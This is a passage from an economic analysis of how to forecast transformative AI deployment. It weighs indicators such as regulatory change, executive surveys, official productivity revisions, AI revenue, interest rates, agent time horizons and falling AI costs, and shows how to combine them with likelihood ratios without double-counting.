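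The most useful figure would be the difference in price between insuring AI that acts alone and insuring AI that needs a person to approve each action. Insurers lose money when they misjudge risk, so this difference would be a more reliable estimate of risk than a vendor's accuracy claim. Doctronic, for instance, said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, while a paper by its own scientists reported that its diagnoses matched doctors' in 80 percent of 500 consultations. Insurers don't publish such prices regularly, so forecasters would probably have to collect quotes from brokers.

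Professional bodies are easier to follow. The AMA classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, as its *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* explains, and a revised version of the classification takes effect in January 2027. A forecaster would learn more from counting new codes for autonomous services than from the total of 43. Growth in that category would be fairly strong evidence, because the AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in keeping it small.

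Audit standards are weaker evidence. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, lets auditors certify that an organization has procedures for managing AI, but a firm can earn the certificate without letting AI decide anything. Certificates would become informative if insurers began charging lower premiums to firms that hold them.

### Laws aimed at developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will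 require independent yearly audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as a first for an American state.

On their own, these laws provide almost no evidence about deployment. They show that legislators take the technology seriously, but legislators would probably have passed much the same laws if they feared cyberattacks and expected no productivity gains. The laws also apply to only a handful of companies and don't change what an insurer or a clinic may do.

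These rules could still affect the timing of AI deployment. If the Commission restricted a widely used model, European firms that had built processes around it would have to switch models or stop using those processes. The Illinois audits could speed up deployment if they gave insurers the information needed to cover AI.

### How much a new rule should change a forecast

Legal change is the easiest of the four kinds of complementary investment to observe. Rules are dated and public, so observers lose almost no lead time waiting for statisticians to collect data. A rule can also be very specific to AI deployment, such as a law that lets software prescribe medication.

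Regulatory adaptation does not reliably come before widespread use. California issued its permit about three years before Waymo's service became large, Zoox received its exemption after half a million people had ridden, and very little use followed the retina system's code. Nobody has counted how often such permissions fail to lead to widespread use, but Cruise and the retina system suggest that it is often.

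Rules can also change for reasons that have little to do with readiness, such as lobbying by device makers for a dedicated Medicare payment system. An accident can close a market quickly, but Cruise's suspension did not end driverless taxis, because Waymo continued to operate them. National differences make the evidence harder to generalize, since a Medicare payment rule does not apply to hospitals in Germany.

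Much deployment needs no new rules. A wholesaler can already rebuild its ordering system around AI, and retailers faced few legal obstacles when they reorganized around computers. So the absence of legal change should lower a forecast of deployment only a little, and mainly for industries like medicine, where the law reserves much of the work for licensed people.

Regulatory adaptation deserves more weight when it is present than when it is absent, but only if the new rules are permanent, cover a large market and settle who pays. If Medicare began paying for results from AI that acts without a clinician, and several large states settled who is liable for it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable. That would raise a 10 percent probability of transformative deployment to about 14 percent. The ratio is a guess, and it is not higher because health care produces only about 8 percent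 of American output. Another Utah pilot or another hundred cleared devices should not change the forecast.

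## Combining the indicators into a forecast

No single indicator of complementary investment is strong enough to support a forecast, so a forecaster has to combine several. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding how much a second indicator adds to the first is hard, because one boom can affect many indicators at once.

### When two signals count as one

In the earlier illustration, a redesign signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised the probability of transformative deployment from 10 to 25 percent, or from odds of 1:9 to 3:9. Suppose a second signal, perhaps a fall in the junior share of hires, also has a ratio of 3 on its own. If the two signals are independent, the odds triple again to 9:9 and the probability is 50 percent. If the second only repeats the first, the probability stays at 25 percent.

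Reports that merely repeat the same claim are easy to find. In October, Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) and Moore's *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (2026) both reported a claim by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI had not paid off for companies outside the technology industry. Together, the two articles provide one piece of evidence.

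Most pairs of signals overlap only partly. The right ratio for the second signal uses only the cases in which the first has already appeared:

ratio for the second signal = (how often it follows the first when transformation is coming) ÷ (how often it follows the first when transformation is not coming)

Suppose that booms tend to set off both signals. After the first appears, the second follows in 80 percent of cases where transformation is coming and 50 percent of cases where it isn't, so its ratio is 1.6 instead of 3. In the earlier set of 1,000 situations, again with invented numbers:

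| Relation between the signals | Both appear and transformation follows | Both appear and it does not | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Partly caused by the same boom | 48 | 90 | 35% |
| The second repeats the first | 60 | 180 | 25% |

Three or four past technologies are too few to estimate how much two signals overlap, but a forecaster can still ask what would make both appear if no transformation were coming. For figures about AI suppliers, the usual answer is the investment boom. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes almost all of the investment growth to AI, and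 the growth in consumer spending largely to rising share prices.

Chip sales, data-centre spending, share prices and GDP growth are close to one signal because they reflect the same investment boom. If a forecaster gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and treated them as independent, a 10 percent probability would rise to 36 percent. Treating them as one signal with the same ratio would raise it to 14 percent.

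A practical rule is to group indicators by cause and take one reading from each group. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, Soto and Thieu, 2026) sorts public indicators into capabilities and costs, firm investment and adoption, and productivity and labour. This rule requires splitting the second group, because a cloud company can build a data centre without any insurer rebuilding its claims department.

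The likelihood ratios suggested so far were 2 for process redesign, 1.2 for supplier spending and 1.5 for major legal change. If all three were present and independent, they would multiply to 3.6 and raise a 10 percent probability to 29 percent. But only supplier spending is clearly present. If the redesign signal appears in 60 percent of cases where transformation is coming and 30 percent where it isn't, its absence has a ratio of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.69, which lowers 10 percent to about 7 percent. This result is illustrative, like the prior, and the Census Bureau's latest survey data on redesign are ten months old.

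### The order in which signals should arrive

The earlier technologies suggest a rough sequence. Regulatory change has no fixed place in it.

| Step | What should happen | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers build capacity and the price of AI falls | Clearly happening |
| 2 | Firms connect their data and let agents act on it | Almost no official data |
| 3 | Firms redesign processes, and some lose output at first | Fewer than one American firm in ten reports any change |
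| 4 | Firms change whom they hire and how they manage | Clear at Anthropic, ambiguous elsewhere |
| 5 | Productivity rises most in the industries that redesigned most | Weak links with adoption |
| 6 | National productivity growth leaves its recent range | Faster than in the 2010s |

In a San Francisco Fed letter (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, uses a coarser sequence of foundational research, then commercial applications and wider adoption, then a transformation of productivity. For electricity, the second stage began with commercial lighting in 1879 and the third came with unit drive in the 1920s. ChatGPT belongs to the second stage, and Daly gives no date for AI's third. Steps 2 to 5 of the table fill the long gap between her second and third stages, when a forecaster most needs information.

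A break in the expected order of the indicators is informative. If suppliers kept building for years and users changed nothing, the fibre boom would be the better comparison. If many firms reported redesign but neither their hiring nor their output changed, the redesign would probably have been superficial or a waste of money.

If national productivity sped up before steps 3 to 5, something other than AI might be the cause. AI might also be working without the usual complements, or a few firms might have changed enough to raise national productivity without the change showing up in surveys of all firms. The United States in late 2026 looks most like this case, so its outcomes need a closer look.

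### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of their firms used AI. Yet 89 percent of the executives reported no effect from AI on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

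The same people expect much more from the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. If all of that were added to the recent trend of 2.2 percent, productivity growth would approach the nearly 3 percent that Syverson gives for 1995–2004. However, some of the gain may already be included in the trend.

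These predictions deserve less weight than the reports about the past. Firms have predicted their use of AI more accurately than its effects, and they can easily expect gains that haven't arrived. But an average over existing firms leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which may change first.

Executives may also overstate what they have gained so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than perceived ones. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes what seems to be an earlier version of the study, which covered about 750 executives and attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". A J-curve would produce such a gap, but so would wishful thinking among the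 executives.

Economists also expect a longer wait for notable gains than they did in January. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which they thought most sectors would wait another two years.

### What the official figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth in output per hour for nonfarm businesses every quarter. The rate is annualized, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The bureau revises the figure as better output data arrive.

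| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July to September 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The first estimates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The later ones come from Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* and Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

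The average revision was one percentage point. The latest one came after estimated GDP growth rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, as Brown (2026) reported in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. A forecaster who reacted to each first estimate would have been too optimistic about AI in March and too pessimistic in August.

Productivity growth is steadier over a year than over a quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate for the year to the third quarter, later revised to 2.4 percent. For calendar 2025, the Bureau put growth at 2.1 percent, between Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent and The Economist's 1.9 percent. All these figures exceed the 1.5 percent of the 2010s, but none is far from the 2.2 percent trend that began in 2022.

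### How much credit AI deserves

Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI* reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how many hours generative AI saved them and estimated that it had raised labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Over three years that is up to about 0.4 points a year, which would be more than half of the recent acceleration in productivity growth. The estimate assumes that people turn saved hours into output. In a study of 200 employees at a technology company, cited by Bove, people who saved time on tasks often took on other work and ended up working longer.

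Other economists credit AI with less. Jason Furman told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Alex Imas had seen no sign of AI in the national figures, but changed position in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after a large upward revision. A later downward revision by the Bureau could remove that evidence.

The evidence from comparing industries is mixed. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that an industry with an AI adoption rate 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points faster. Adoption accounted for 19 percent of the differences in growth between industries, but only 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry added to the national acceleration, which also depends on the industry's size.

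Syverson ran a similar comparison and found a positive link that could be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which sped up a lot while using little AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubles, but Syverson acknowledges that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit is a risky way to find a result.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

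The way the growth came about also suggests investment more than reorganization:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

If capital earns 40 percent of income and data centres raise the growth of capital per hour from 2 to 3.5 percent, output per hour grows 0.6 percentage points faster without any change in how firms work. That would be most of the acceleration since 2022. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP and that TFP growth had turned negative in 2026, though he said this before the strong third quarter.

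The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tries to distinguish a lasting change in productivity growth from noise. Its model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low average growth, and estimates the probability that it is now in a high-growth period. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent using output per hour and 21 percent using total factor productivity. A forecaster should not multiply these probabilities or treat them as independent evidence, since both measures use largely the same data on output and hours.

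When the same model was run on data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, with the one for output per hour ahead, but neither established that the 1990s boom was under way. So a low probability for TFP is weak evidence against an AI acceleration, and better evidence that reorganization hasn't yet contributed much.

### Revenue, adoption and interest rates

Some forecasters would rather watch a simpler indicator than complementary investment, and AI revenue is the most tempting one. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

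Revenue is a better signal than data-centre spending because customers have to keep paying. It is hard to fake, and companies report it quickly. But resellers and falling prices distort it, as they do other measures of AI spending. Revenue also multiplied in years when nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. Its ratio should probably be somewhat higher than that of data-centre spending, and a forecaster should not count both in full.

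Adoption rates are weaker indicators. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Even a perfect count would not show whether firms had reorganized to use AI, just as the count of electric motors in 1909 did not show whether factories had been redesigned around them.

Interest rates have the advantage of reflecting the expectations of investors, who lose money when they are wrong. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) sets out Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's theory that people who expect to be far richer, or expect not to survive, have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and long-term real interest rates rise. In the simplest textbook version, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises real rates by about one point. If investors expected explosive growth, the rise in rates would therefore be obvious, but the effect of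 a 0.7-point acceleration would be hard to distinguish from other causes.

The evidence so far does not show the expected overall rise in yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term Treasury yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* replicates the fall around releases by the leading laboratories, but finds that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Across both kinds of release, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

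Yields have since risen. Baker reports that the ten-year Treasury rate rose by about one point over the past year and that most observers attribute this mainly to AI spending, but suspects that investors instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. Even if the common view is right, the cause is companies borrowing and spending on data centres, so interest rates belong in the same group as chip sales. In their Federal Reserve note, Allen and colleagues contrast financial markets, which react strongly to AI news, with data on output and jobs, which show few signs of broad change. It is safer to compare market prices with one's own forecast than to multiply them into it as evidence.

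### Agents that need few complements

All of these calculations assume that AI, like electricity and computers, needs costly changes around it. The most serious objection to using complementary investment as an indicator is that AI agents may not need such changes. An agent can read the same emails as a clerk, use the same claims software and follow the same written instructions. Firms hire new people every week without redesigning anything, and a good enough agent might fit in as easily. It could also do much of the complementary work itself, such as reconciling the insurer's three databases.

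The first of two trends that support this is the growing length of tasks that agents can complete unaided. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the horizon would pass a 40-hour week in about two months and a working month in about ten.

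The other trend is the falling price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 now would cost about 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. Old equipment delayed electrification because it was cheap to keep, but few old processes could compete for long with AI at these prices.

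The opposing evidence mainly concerns what happens around the agent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically become gains for firms, and that quality can stagnate or fall when a task lies outside what a model does well. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task, and a person needs 4 hours to check the result and redoes the task if the agent failed.

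| Agent's success rate | Human hours per piece of work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 + 10 = 14 | 30% |
| 90% | 4 + 2 = 6 | 70% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% |

As the agent improves, the 4 hours of checking become all the work that remains. Reducing them requires automatic tests, sampling rules and clear responsibility for errors, which are all complementary investments. Better agents may therefore raise the return on complements instead of removing the need for them. Even at Anthropic, human attention became the bottleneck, and the company restructured in response.

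However, that restructuring took only about a year. A weaker version of the objection, that complements still matter but arrive faster, seems likely to be right for at least some kinds of work. It would undermine a forecast nearly as much, because a survey conducted every two years is too infrequent to provide advance notice of a change that takes one year.

A forecaster can allow for the objection that a transformation may need few complements by splitting the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster assigns 3 of the prior's 10 percentage points to a transformation of this kind. Before such a transformation, the redesign signal would appear only as often as it does when no transformation is coming.

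| | Transformation with the usual complements | Transformation with few complements | No transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations out of 1,000 | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| Signal appears | 42 | 6 | 180 |
| No signal | 28 | 24 | 720 |

The probability after a signal falls from 25 percent to 48 ÷ 228, or 21 percent. Without a signal, it rises from 5 percent to 52 ÷ 772, or about 7 percent. The indicator is now less informative whether or not a signal appears, and the route with few complements accounts for nearly half of the probability that remains without one.

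If deployment took that route, firms that had adopted agents without changing their processes would begin to report large gains, and spending on consultants and integration would fall relative to spending on AI. But so far, the companies Anthropic interviewed report low value from uses that fit into the existing working day.

### Change concentrated in a few firms

Surveys can also miss a transformation that starts in very few firms. If one firm in a thousand had rebuilt itself around AI, the Census Bureau would find about 117 among 117,000 responses, and the published share would be 0.1 percent. Yet if those firms produced 10 percent of output and their productivity grew 15 points faster, they would add 1.5 points to national growth, about as much as the acceleration of the late 1990s. Weighting firms by employment only partly solves this, because firms that run on agents may have few employees.

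Furman divides companies into three groups. Some have lower productivity because they employ people to explore AI but have not yet worked out how to use it. Most have not really applied it. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and gained substantially. The average productivity gain is close to zero, and so is the typical survey answer, even though one group is changing fast.

Industry data suggest that recent productivity growth is narrow. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth and added up the contributions, starting with the smallest. Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, industries with about 64 percent of the economy's value added contributed nothing on balance. The other 36 percent produced the whole annual gain of about 2.5 percent, which implies that their productivity grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Data processing, publishing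 and computer systems design were among the strong contributors. Retail was too, so AI can't explain all of the concentration.

Growth concentrated in a few industries may or may not spread. Computer makers led the 1990s acceleration before other industries joined in, but industrial robots stayed in a few industries for decades. The 64 percent figure could serve as an indicator. If growth held up for several years, a fall in the figure would mean that gains were spreading, while a steady figure would mean that the boom was still limited to a few industries.

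AI laboratories need separate attention because they could change other firms' prospects without showing up in national statistics. The rise in Anthropic's quarterly revenue amounts to about $62 billion a year, which is at most 0.2 percent of American output, since some customers are abroad and the company buys much of its computing from others. Carollo and colleagues note that AI tools are already speeding up research, including AI research. If laboratories that have reorganized around agents produce better agents sooner, the route with few complements becomes more likely for all other firms, and the first evidence would appear inside perhaps half a dozen companies.

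A forecaster needs quarterly data on agent hours, review time, hiring and output per employee from the same group of leading companies, rather than from a random sample of firms. Such a panel would over-represent enthusiasts and reveal little about the typical firm, but it would help show how far the leaders are ahead of everyone else. If the leaders pull far ahead and competitors start copying their methods, the usual signals should follow. If the gap keeps widening and nobody copies them, the leaders may instead take their competitors' customers, and the industry would change without most of its firms redesigning anything.
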